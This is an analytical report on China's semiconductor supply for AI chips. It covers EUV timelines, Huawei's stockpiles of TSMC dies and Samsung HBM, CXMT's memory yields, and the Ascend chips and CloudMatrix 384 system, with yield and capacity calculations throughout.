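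The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Meeting either date would mean producing a few chips in a laboratory. Volume production requires a machine that runs day and night, aligns layers to within a few nanometres and yields enough good dies to justify its cost. UBS thinks China is unlikely to have EUV tools within ten years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who also doubt that China can develop a viable machine in that time, and who suspect that the publicity is partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are futile.

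The AI Futures Project estimates that China will produce 5 nm chips with EUV machines at commercial scale between 2037 and 2039. The project compares the Shenzhen prototype to the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with ASML's EUV machines 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, and the estimate adds that gap to 2025. A second estimate, which counts from the start of each side's industrial effort, gives 2038 to 2044.

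These dates rest on a single precedent, and China's situation differs from ASML's. ASML spent years trying xenon before it settled on tin. China already knows that tin works and can hire people who helped to discover this. It also has state money and a captive market, and its engineers may get growing help from AI, which the AI Futures Project counts among the largest uncertainties. But ASML could rely on Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, both already world leaders, while China has to create such suppliers as it builds the machine. Even for older DUV processes, Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that records the pattern on the wafer.

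Knowing which technical approach works probably saves China more time in designing an EUV machine than in making it reliable. ASML took most of a decade to make its own machines reliable. It had its first full prototype in 2010, and chipmakers did not use its EUV machines commercially until 2019. China could therefore meet its 2028 target and still print nearly all its advanced chips with DUV machines well into the 2030s.

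## Stockpiles of foreign dies and memory

In 2024 and 2025 Huawei made its AI chips largely from stockpiled foreign parts. TSMC made many of the logic dies, believing they were for another Chinese company, and Samsung made most of the memory. These stocks kept Huawei's production going while SMIC learned to make large dies. The memory stockpile helped less, because Chinese memory makers were further from being able to replace it.

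### Why buyers move first

A company that expects a ban has good reason to buy early. Suppose that holding a part for a year costs 20 percent of its price in interest, storage and the risk of obsolescence, and that a ban would make the part five times as expensive. Buying early then costs an extra 0.2 times the price and saves 4 times the price if the ban comes, so it pays whenever the chance of a ban is above 0.2 ÷ 4, or 5 percent. A fivefold increase is realistic. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Shenzhen broker as saying that a unit of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

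Buyers are usually much more than 5 percent sure that new controls are coming. Patel and colleagues note that the United States tends to release its controls on an announced schedule and that companies can easily guess most of the contents. Washington can hardly avoid giving some warning, because it has to consult the allies whose companies make the goods, and law-abiding firms need time to change their contracts. Sellers are also happy to help buyers stockpile, because they are about to lose a customer and can charge extra for rushed orders.

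How long a stock of parts lasts depends on how much of the need new suppliers can meet:

months covered = parts in stock ÷ (parts used per month − parts from new suppliers per month)

The ban has little effect on output if the new suppliers catch up before the stock runs out; otherwise, output falls to whatever they can supply. Stockpiling therefore works best when the buyer knows roughly how long the new suppliers will take to catch up.

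### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

After 2020 TSMC could no longer make advanced chips for Huawei, and SMIC struggled to make large AI dies in quantity. Huawei evaded the restriction and stockpiled TSMC dies through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, the largest designer of Bitcoin-mining chips. Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were for its own products. TSMC made nearly three million that matched the design Sophgo ordered and probably ended up with Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI puts the purchases at about $500 million, which is about $170 per die.

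SMIC would have needed about 17 months to make the 2.9 million dies at the rate Morgan Stanley estimated for 2025, which was 7,000 wafers a month for AI chips. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², the size used in the Ascend 910C. If 30 percent of them work, as Morgan Stanley expected of SMIC's AI chips at the end of 2025, each wafer yields 24 good dies, and 2.9 million dies take about 120,000 wafers.

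The Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and the 910C uses two. By Patel and colleagues' figures, the TSMC dies were enough for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, even if packaging ruined a fifth of them. SMIC was also making dies by then, so the stockpile lasted longer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months and SMIC to have enough capacity to take over by the end of 2025, so Huawei seems to have had enough logic dies to last until then.

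The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported. TSMC stopped making and selling the dies, and the Commerce Department opened an investigation. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden administration adds 16 new companies to Entity List*. In April 2025, Claims Journal cited two people familiar with the investigation who said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

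In January 2025 the US government responded with two rules, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025). One added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List, partly because they posed a "risk of diversion to Huawei" (quoted in JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*). The other, the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, requires foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the US government has approved or authorised the designer, or the foundry can show otherwise.

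The foundry rule's status soon became uncertain. In May 2025 the new administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls issued in the same month as the foundry rule. A July 2026 letter to the Bureau, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), said this had created a loophole in the foundry rule that "remains open today". In November 2026 the Bureau issued a new rule that gives foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Foundries can no longer rely on the customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a chip is. TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, 2026).

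None of this could recover dies that Huawei already had. A year after the discovery, TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that these were the same dies TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not newer ones. That is consistent with Huawei using up a stockpile. But although TSMC had closed one channel, Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to get other chips from it, including network switches, which Huawei was also stockpiling, and 5 nm data-centre processors.

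### Thirteen million stacks of memory

The memory stockpile was larger, and Chinese companies built it openly. In August 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported that companies from Huawei to small start-ups had been stockpiling HBM since early that year because they expected US controls. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half of 2024.

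Samsung was the natural supplier because it had failed to win a place in Western AI chip supply chains and so had HBM to sell. Patel and colleagues say that its Chinese customers passed the memory on to Huawei. Until December 2024 Samsung could sell HBM to most Chinese companies without a US licence, but the legality of passing it on to Huawei was more doubtful because of the 2020 rule on foreign-made chips. SK Hynix says that it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

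The Bureau announced the HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those four weeks, out of 11.4 million in all. They put the total at 13 million with other suppliers and routes included. Samsung presumably had much of the December shipments in its warehouses already, since four weeks is very little time to make 7 million stacks. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the last-minute purchases at more than $1 billion, or more than $140 a stack.

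The sources disagree about which memory the rule covered. Patel and colleagues say that it restricted anything more advanced than HBM2E, the older generation that made up most of the stockpile. But the Bureau stated that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded the rule's threshold, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces New Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Controls*. The Bureau's account seems more likely, because it wrote the rule and because buyers had little reason to rush for memory that would stay legal.

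*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that the controls applied to Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule. Washington therefore had the legal power to stop the Korean shipments and chose to give four weeks' notice.

### How fast Huawei used the memory

The memory stacks hold 16 gigabytes each, so an Ascend 910B with 64 gigabytes needs four and a 910C with 128 needs eight. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, assuming Huawei got every stack and wasted none. Epoch AI assumes instead that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks and that 80 percent of packages worked. It then subtracts the stacks Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025.

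| Step | Calculation | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks that reached Huawei | 13 million × 0.8 | 10.4 million |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 | 1.5 million |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 10.4 − 1.5 − 6.1 | 2.8 million |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs (2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8). Epoch AI raises this estimate to 430,000 on the speculative assumption that smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

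The remainder is a fairly small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to both assumptions:

910Cs left = (13 million × Huawei's share × packaging yield − 6.08 million) ÷ 8

The finished chips contain 6.08 million stacks. If Huawei received 70 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, the leftover memory would be enough for 150,000 chips. If it received 90 percent, there would be enough for 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten points has the same effect. With both at 70 percent, only about 36,000 chips' worth would be left, and with both at 90 percent, about 560,000. The 13 million figure also appears to be a single estimate, since Epoch AI's number matches Patel and colleagues', and an error in it would matter just as much.

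The same method gives a rough estimate of the effect of the four weeks' notice. If Huawei received 80 percent of the 7 million stacks, its share was enough for 7 million × 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 560,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly as many as Epoch AI estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025. An immediate ban might not have stopped all of those shipments, but it would have brought the memory shortage forward by many months.

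### Whether the stock has run out

Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI projects that the stockpile will last into 2026 and assumes it will be used up by the end of that year. Both forecasts come from models. The Chinese government seems to have expected a shortage too. In trade talks in 2025 it asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, but according to Patel and colleagues it did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines.

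By November 2026, HBM was scarce in China. Stan, citing The Information, reports that Huawei had asked some customers to find their own HBM and had told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source.

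The HBM3E price that the Shenzhen broker quoted doesn't prove that Huawei's 2024 stockpile is gone. Most of that stockpile was HBM2E, which is too slow for Huawei's new chips. The 910C gets about 3.2 terabytes per second from eight stacks, or 0.4 from each. The Ascend 950DT, the high-bandwidth version of Huawei's 2026 flagship, needs 4 terabytes per second from only four stacks, or 1 from each. Huawei could therefore have HBM2E left over and still badly need HBM3E.

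Epoch AI assumes that Huawei puts its old memory into more 910Cs and its newer memory into the 950DT. A teardown of a recently made 910C, or news that Huawei had stopped making them, would provide better evidence. The stockpile is most likely nearly or completely used up, but the drawdown is uncertain enough that several hundred thousand chips' worth could have carried over into 2026, and some could remain.

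### Buying machines ahead of the rules

Stockpiled machines are more valuable than stockpiled dies and memory because they add production capacity. A lithography or etching machine can process wafers for many years, as long as its owner can get spare parts and servicing. An equipment ban therefore mainly limits how much a chipmaker can expand or improve after it takes effect.

Chinese companies have bought chipmaking equipment on a very large scale, including roughly 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network of factories spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024, 27 percent more than the year before. Huawei bought almost none in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest customer by 2024. Patel and colleagues also raise the possibility that more than $30 billion worth of imported equipment was diverted to Huawei's factories.

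The memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. The December 2024 additions to the list did not include CXMT, so it could keep buying.

Spending figures can't show how much of this was stockpiling, because a company building new factories would buy many of the same machines without any threat of controls. The Dutch company Besi, for example, makes machines that bond dies together. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, according to Epoch AI, which calls the signal noisy. US rules don't cover Besi's die-bonding machines. Chinese buyers may be buying them early because they fear the rules soon will, or they may need them for Huawei's plan to stack logic dies.

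Some equipment also reached China illegally. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay a penalty of more than $252 million for 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The machines were worth about $126 million, less than 2 percent of what Huawei's network spent on equipment in 2024. Purchases that were legal at the time probably matter far more.

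China can buy more easily because allied export rules lag behind American ones. Patel and colleagues found that many important suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. In April 2026 the chair of the House Select Committee on China asked the State Department to press the Dutch government over reports that ASML would begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026).

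The MATCH Act could set off another rush to stockpile. Its 150-day deadline for allied governments would give Chinese buyers about five months' notice, compared with the four weeks in which Samsung shipped 7 million stacks. Machines take longer to build than memory, so fewer could arrive in that time. Spare parts are easier to store, and a stock of them would weaken the bill's ban on servicing until the parts ran out.

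## Making high-bandwidth memory in China

The stockpile of foreign HBM is nearly used up, so Chinese chip designers need Chinese HBM, but very little of it exists. CXMT, the Chinese maker furthest ahead, produces ordinary memory on nearly the same scale as Micron, but in October 2026 only 20 to 30 percent of its most advanced HBM worked. Analysts at SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI consider memory, not logic dies, the main limit on how many AI chips China can make.

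### How manufacturers build a stack

An HBM stack usually has eight or 12 memory dies on top of a base die that manages the signals. The memory dies are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. A factory prints them on wafers in much the same way as logic dies. Turning them into a stack takes several more steps:

1. An etching tool cuts thousands of deep, narrow holes into the wafer, and deposition tools line them and fill them with copper. These through-silicon vias will carry signals and power between the layers.
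2. Testing equipment finds the dies that work.
3. The factory glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds it down from the back to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs.
4. A dicing tool cuts the wafer into dies, which are now thin enough to crack or warp easily.
5. A bonding tool stacks the good dies and joins their copper connections with tiny solder bumps. A filler between the layers holds them together and helps to carry away heat.
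6. Testing equipment checks the finished stack.

One bad layer can ruin the stack because signals to the upper dies pass through the lower ones, and the factory can't take a bonded stack apart to replace a die. Spare connections and memory cells can make up for small faults, but not for a cracked die. If each layer has the same chance p of being added without fatal damage, the yield of a stack with n layers is pⁿ.

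| Success rate per layer | Eight-layer stacks that work | 12-layer stacks that work |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Testing the dies before stacking is essential. If only 35 percent of dies worked and a factory stacked them eight high without testing them, about one stack in 4,400 (0.35⁸) would contain only working dies.

That 35 percent is an estimate for CXMT. In the SemiAnalysis report *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) assume that 35 percent of the company's HBM3 dies pass the first test and that 70 percent of its eight-layer stacks survive assembly. The overall yield is then about 25 percent, so one working stack requires about 33 dies (8 ÷ (0.35 × 0.70)). A 70 percent assembly yield implies a success rate of 95.6 percent per layer. At that rate, 59 percent of 12-layer stacks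 would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent. Wang and colleagues expect each layer to be harder to add in taller stacks, so the real 12-layer yield is probably lower.

By Wang and colleagues' own figures, CXMT loses far more dies before stacking begins than during it, although they describe stacking as the company's major obstacle. HBM dies are larger than ordinary memory dies and must meet stricter standards. Wang and colleagues also suspect that CXMT's yields on this generation of ordinary memory are below the 85 to 90 percent normal for a mature process. Even if every assembled stack worked, the overall yield would rise to only 35 percent.

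### CXMT's path to HBM3E

CXMT began in 2016 as a project of the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei. The city's investment funds paid for about 80 percent of the first phase. Much of CXMT's original technology came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents and says it obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. It also hired engineers from Qimonda and Micron, and many more from South Korea and Taiwan. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to CXMT.

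Hefei kept funding CXMT through nearly a decade of losses, until the company made its first annual profit in 2025. In July 2026 CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) by listing its shares in Shanghai, according to The Investor, a South Korean business news site.

CXMT has found HBM harder to make than ordinary memory. Zuhair reported in *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that the company had sent samples to Huawei, but mass production slipped. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin*, published in January 2026, attributed the delay to technical difficulties and requirements to use domestic suppliers. Around the same time, Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited South Korean reporting that CXMT had only enough supplies for a sample run. In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 consistently and thought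 it might skip HBM3.

The next generation, HBM3E, sends data over 1,024 lines at up to 9.6 gigabits per second each, so a stack can move

1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes per second

or about 1.2 terabytes. That is half as much again as standard HBM3. On 31 August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, meaning trial runs whose specifications may still change. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors, but none of the three companies has confirmed this.

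*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 28 October 2026) reported that CXMT would start producing advanced AI memory even though as little as 20 percent of its output was usable. Two people familiar with the matter put the yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and an update intended to raise yields. Its HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign equivalents.

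The two reports are consistent if the summer's output was for testing and the October decision was about making stacks to sell. A company would normally raise a 20 percent yield before selling anything. CXMT can start selling earlier because its customers have few other sources, and buyers on the unofficial market pay several times the normal price.

Speed may be a bigger problem than price. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 than to SK Hynix's HBM3E. A standard HBM3 stack moves about 0.8 terabytes per second, but Huawei's Ascend 950DT needs 1 terabyte per second from each of its four stacks. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to make up the shortfall with custom memory that doesn't follow the industry standard.

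Huawei is working on custom designs. It will present one at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026). The design has 4,096 data lines, four times as many as HBM3E, and is made by bonding five whole wafers together before cutting them into stacks. Bonding whole wafers allows much denser connections, but the factory can't select working dies before stacking them. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer worked, all five layers would work in only 59 percent of stacks, before accounting for repairs or bonding faults. A conference paper is also weak evidence of when a factory could make such a stack in quantity.

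In late November Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume. How far behind CXMT is depends on the milestone. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, about two years before CXMT's trial runs. CXMT plans to expand production in 2027, which would make the gap at least three years. People familiar with the company estimated the gap at three to five years, according to The Investor. By mid-2026 Samsung and SK Hynix were already making HBM4 and sending customers samples of HBM4E.

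### How much CXMT could make

Wang and colleagues estimate how many wafers CXMT starts each month and how many of them are for HBM. The figures after 2025 are forecasts.

| End of year | HBM wafer starts a month | All memory wafer starts a month | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

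Yield matters as much as the number of wafers. If a wafer holds 500 HBM dies and the overall yield is 25 percent, it produces about 15 working eight-layer stacks, so 30,000 wafers a month produce about 460,000. At that rate, CXMT would need more than two years to match the 13 million stacks China had stockpiled by the end of 2024. At a 70 percent yield, it would need about ten months.

The forecast growth also depends on CXMT moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, against its commercial interest. CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer of ordinary memory as from a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide shortage lifted its operating margin to about 70 percent in early 2026. Its share prospectus does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues assume that the government will push CXMT to make the switch. That is plausible, since state investors own more than 30 percent of the company,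 but no published commitment supports their specific numbers.

Smaller companies have added little to China's HBM output so far. XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, works with its sister company YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory. YMTC already bonds whole wafers together to make its flash chips, and Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output* predicts that YMTC will concentrate on assembling HBM with local partners. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. JHICC, in Fujian province, makes the older HBM2E. TrendForce reports that JHICC's yields have improved but that its small output is used mainly for testing and niche products. Swaysure, in Shenzhen, may start making HBM later.

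### Which tools remain restricted

Export controls restrict the tools for making the dies and their vertical connections more than the tools for stacking the dies. Epoch AI lists the tools that fill the vias with copper as controlled. Among suppliers of tools that etch the via holes, the rules restrict the American company Lam Research but not its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron. Thinning tools face limited restrictions, and most machines that dice wafers, align and bond layers, and inspect the results are not controlled.

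The bonding machines that the South Korean company Hanmi makes for HBM3 are an exception. Patel and colleagues don't think this restriction matters much, because CXMT can use older machines more slowly at little extra cost. The packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for vias and stacking, so CXMT could outsource those steps if rules targeted it alone. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* describes several Chinese toolmakers that are developing or already shipping equipment for HBM assembly. According to Epoch AI, in March 2026 Naura unveiled a hybrid bonder, which joins copper pads directly, without solder.

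CXMT has fewer alternatives in the wafer factory. It can in principle make its next generation of memory without EUV lithography, as Micron did at the same stage, but Wang and colleagues expect a process without EUV to be harder to design for and to have lower yields at first. The research firm Citrini, cited in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026*, lists lithography equipment among the main near-term limits on Chinese memory makers' expansion.

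### Why memory became the limit

Until 2025, most discussion of Chinese AI chips concerned logic dies. Patel and colleagues changed the focus by comparing the supply of dies with the supply of memory. They calculated that SMIC could make enough dies in 2025 for a million Ascend 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, in addition to the dies from TSMC. But they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends, because it lacked the HBM for more. For 2026, they estimated that SMIC could make enough dies for more than 5 million 910Cs, but that CXMT would make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of those chips.

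Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It estimates that Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. Most of that gap comes from memory. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips have 2.7 times as much arithmetic power for each gigabyte (73 × 2.7 ≈ 197).

These two analyses are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its estimates of CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis. Both may also be too optimistic about Chinese memory. Epoch AI expected enough domestic HBM for about 240,000 Ascends in 2026, or nearly a million stacks, which seems high given that CXMT is only now preparing limited production. If the estimate is too high, memory is an even tighter limit.

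Other evidence supports this. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers could not get enough advanced memory to raise output. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose, according to Popa. Part of that increase reflects the worldwide memory shortage, so the price rises are weaker evidence about the controls than Beijing's request for HBM in the 2025 trade talks.

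The main objection is that some AI chips don't need HBM. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 output, about 750,000 chips, is a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, probably similar to the kind used in phones. This version suits prefill. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, the chip at peak rates needs 1.4 seconds of arithmetic to read an input of 10,000 tokens and only 0.04 seconds to fetch the model from memory, so faster memory would hardly help. In decode for a single user, however, it takes 2.5 times as long as the HBM version.

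The supply of HBM therefore limits Chinese decode capacity much more than the total number of chips does. A data centre can use chips with slower memory to read inputs and HBM chips to write answers, which works best for jobs with long inputs and short answers. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for serving leading models at scale and for modern reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from how well they score. Huawei's published plans through 2029 also rely on much faster memory rather than on more chips with slower memory.

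## Huawei's Ascend chips and the systems built from them

Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026 has about half the peak arithmetic rate of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei compensates by wiring many more chips into a single machine than Nvidia does. This works well with 384 chips, at least in Huawei's own tests. Huawei has also announced machines with thousands of chips, but it hasn't published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge them. Bigger machines don't increase the total supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the Ascends Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's output.

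### The chips and the roadmap

In September 2025, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last (Xu 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The table compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's, using dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Date | 8-bit rate | 4-bit rate | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
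|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2023 | 750 | none | 64 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 1,500 | none | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 (planned) | 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 8 or more |
| Ascend 970 (planned) | 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 |
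| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 |

A test by Huawei's engineers implies that the 910C's peak 8-bit rate is about 1,500 trillion operations per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that each chip read 6,688 tokens per second, or 4.45 for every trillion operations per second of peak rate (6,688 ÷ 4.45 ≈ 1,500). The 910B has one of the 910C's two dies, so its rate should be half the 910C's.

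By this measure the 950 is a third slower than the chip it replaces. It has much less silicon, about 800 mm² of logic compared with 1,330, and its rate per square millimetre is only about 11 percent higher. Its main improvement is in number formats. The 910C does 8-bit arithmetic on integers, while the 950 also supports 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which cover a wider range of values and suit training better.

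At 4 bits, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950, and Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. But at Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the B300 provides only 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The $20,000 figure is a guess made before Huawei and other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20 to 50 percent in September 2026. If the increase should be added to that figure, the B300 also provides more bandwidth per dollar.

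At its annual conference that month, Huawei announced earlier release dates for its next generation of chips, the 960, which it has split into two versions, like the 950. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026) reports that the 960DT will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, and the 960PR in the third quarter, one quarter ahead. The 970 is still due in 2028, and Huawei added a 980 for 2029.

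Customers may gain less time than this suggests. According to 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, the large systems built from the 960 will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 with air cooling and in the fourth with liquid cooling. Xu had originally planned for the fourth quarter. In an interview at the conference (凤凰网, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达*, 2026), Xu said that systems built from the 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin around the end of the year. Huawei is unlikely to replace a chip in volume within weeks of launching it, so "ready" probably means something short of mass production. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, cautions that some of the announced numbers still need a datasheet to confirm them.

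If the 960DT reaches customers early in 2027, Rubin will be about nine times as fast at 4 bits as Huawei's best chip (35,000 ÷ 4,000). Before the new schedule, Epoch AI projected that the ratio would be 17.5 in 2027.

### One logic die, two kinds of memory

Huawei designed the 950 around what Chinese factories could make. SMIC got better yields on small dies, so the chip has two of about 400 mm² each. Chinese HBM barely existed when production began in early 2026, so Huawei designed a version that doesn't use it.

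That version, the 950PR, has 128 GB of memory that Huawei calls HiBL 1.0. Xu described it as a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities. The 950PR also has half the bandwidth of the 910C, which is consistent with a switch to slower memory.

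Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill and for the recommendation systems of shops and social networks, which also need a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The chip is less specialised than those uses suggest, because it can perform 625 8-bit operations for every byte it fetches from memory, close to the H100's 591. It has more memory than an H100 and roughly half the 8-bit rate and bandwidth, so it could also generate answers at about half the H100's speed. Epoch AI compares it to the RTX Pro 6000, a cheaper Nvidia chip with the same 4-bit rate and bandwidth.

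The 950DT is the more unusual design. It can perform 250 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory, so it has plenty of bandwidth for its modest arithmetic rate. This balance suits decode and reinforcement learning. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for this chip.

Huawei also lists a 950DT with 96 GB of memory instead of 144, at the same 4 terabytes per second. Epoch AI infers that this version has eight memory dies in each of its four stacks instead of 12, which would match what CXMT can make. A faulty stack can't explain the difference, because losing one of the four would leave 108 GB and cut the bandwidth to 3 terabytes per second. With eight-die stacks, each chip would need 32 memory dies instead of 48, so the same number of working dies would be enough for 50% more chips. The smaller memory leaves less room for large models and long conversations.

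### Joining 384 chips

A model too large for one chip has to run on several, which spend part of their time waiting for each other's data. A faster network shortens the wait, so a designer loses less performance by dividing the work among many weak chips. Huawei has made telecommunications equipment for more than three decades, and it competes best with Nvidia in networking.

CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks, four of which hold nothing but switches. Zuo and colleagues describe a network with two tiers:

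1. Each server holds eight Ascends, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. Every Ascend can reach all seven.
2. Each of those seven switch chips has 16 links out of the server, leading to 16 different switch chips in the switch racks. The seven groups of 16 form seven parallel networks.
3. Each switch chip in the switch racks has 48 ports, one for every server.

The links out of a server can carry as much data as its chips can send, so all the chips can send at full speed at once, which makes the network "non-blocking." Bandwidth between servers is less than 3 percent lower than within a server, and the delay is less than a microsecond longer. A 910C can send about 400 gigabytes per second to any of the other 383 chips in the system. In Nvidia's Blackwell systems, a chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in its group of 72, but only 100 to a chip outside it.

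The system has 384 chips because each switch has 48 ports, one for each server, and each server holds eight chips. A larger network would need switches with more ports, a third tier of switches, or fewer paths between distant chips.

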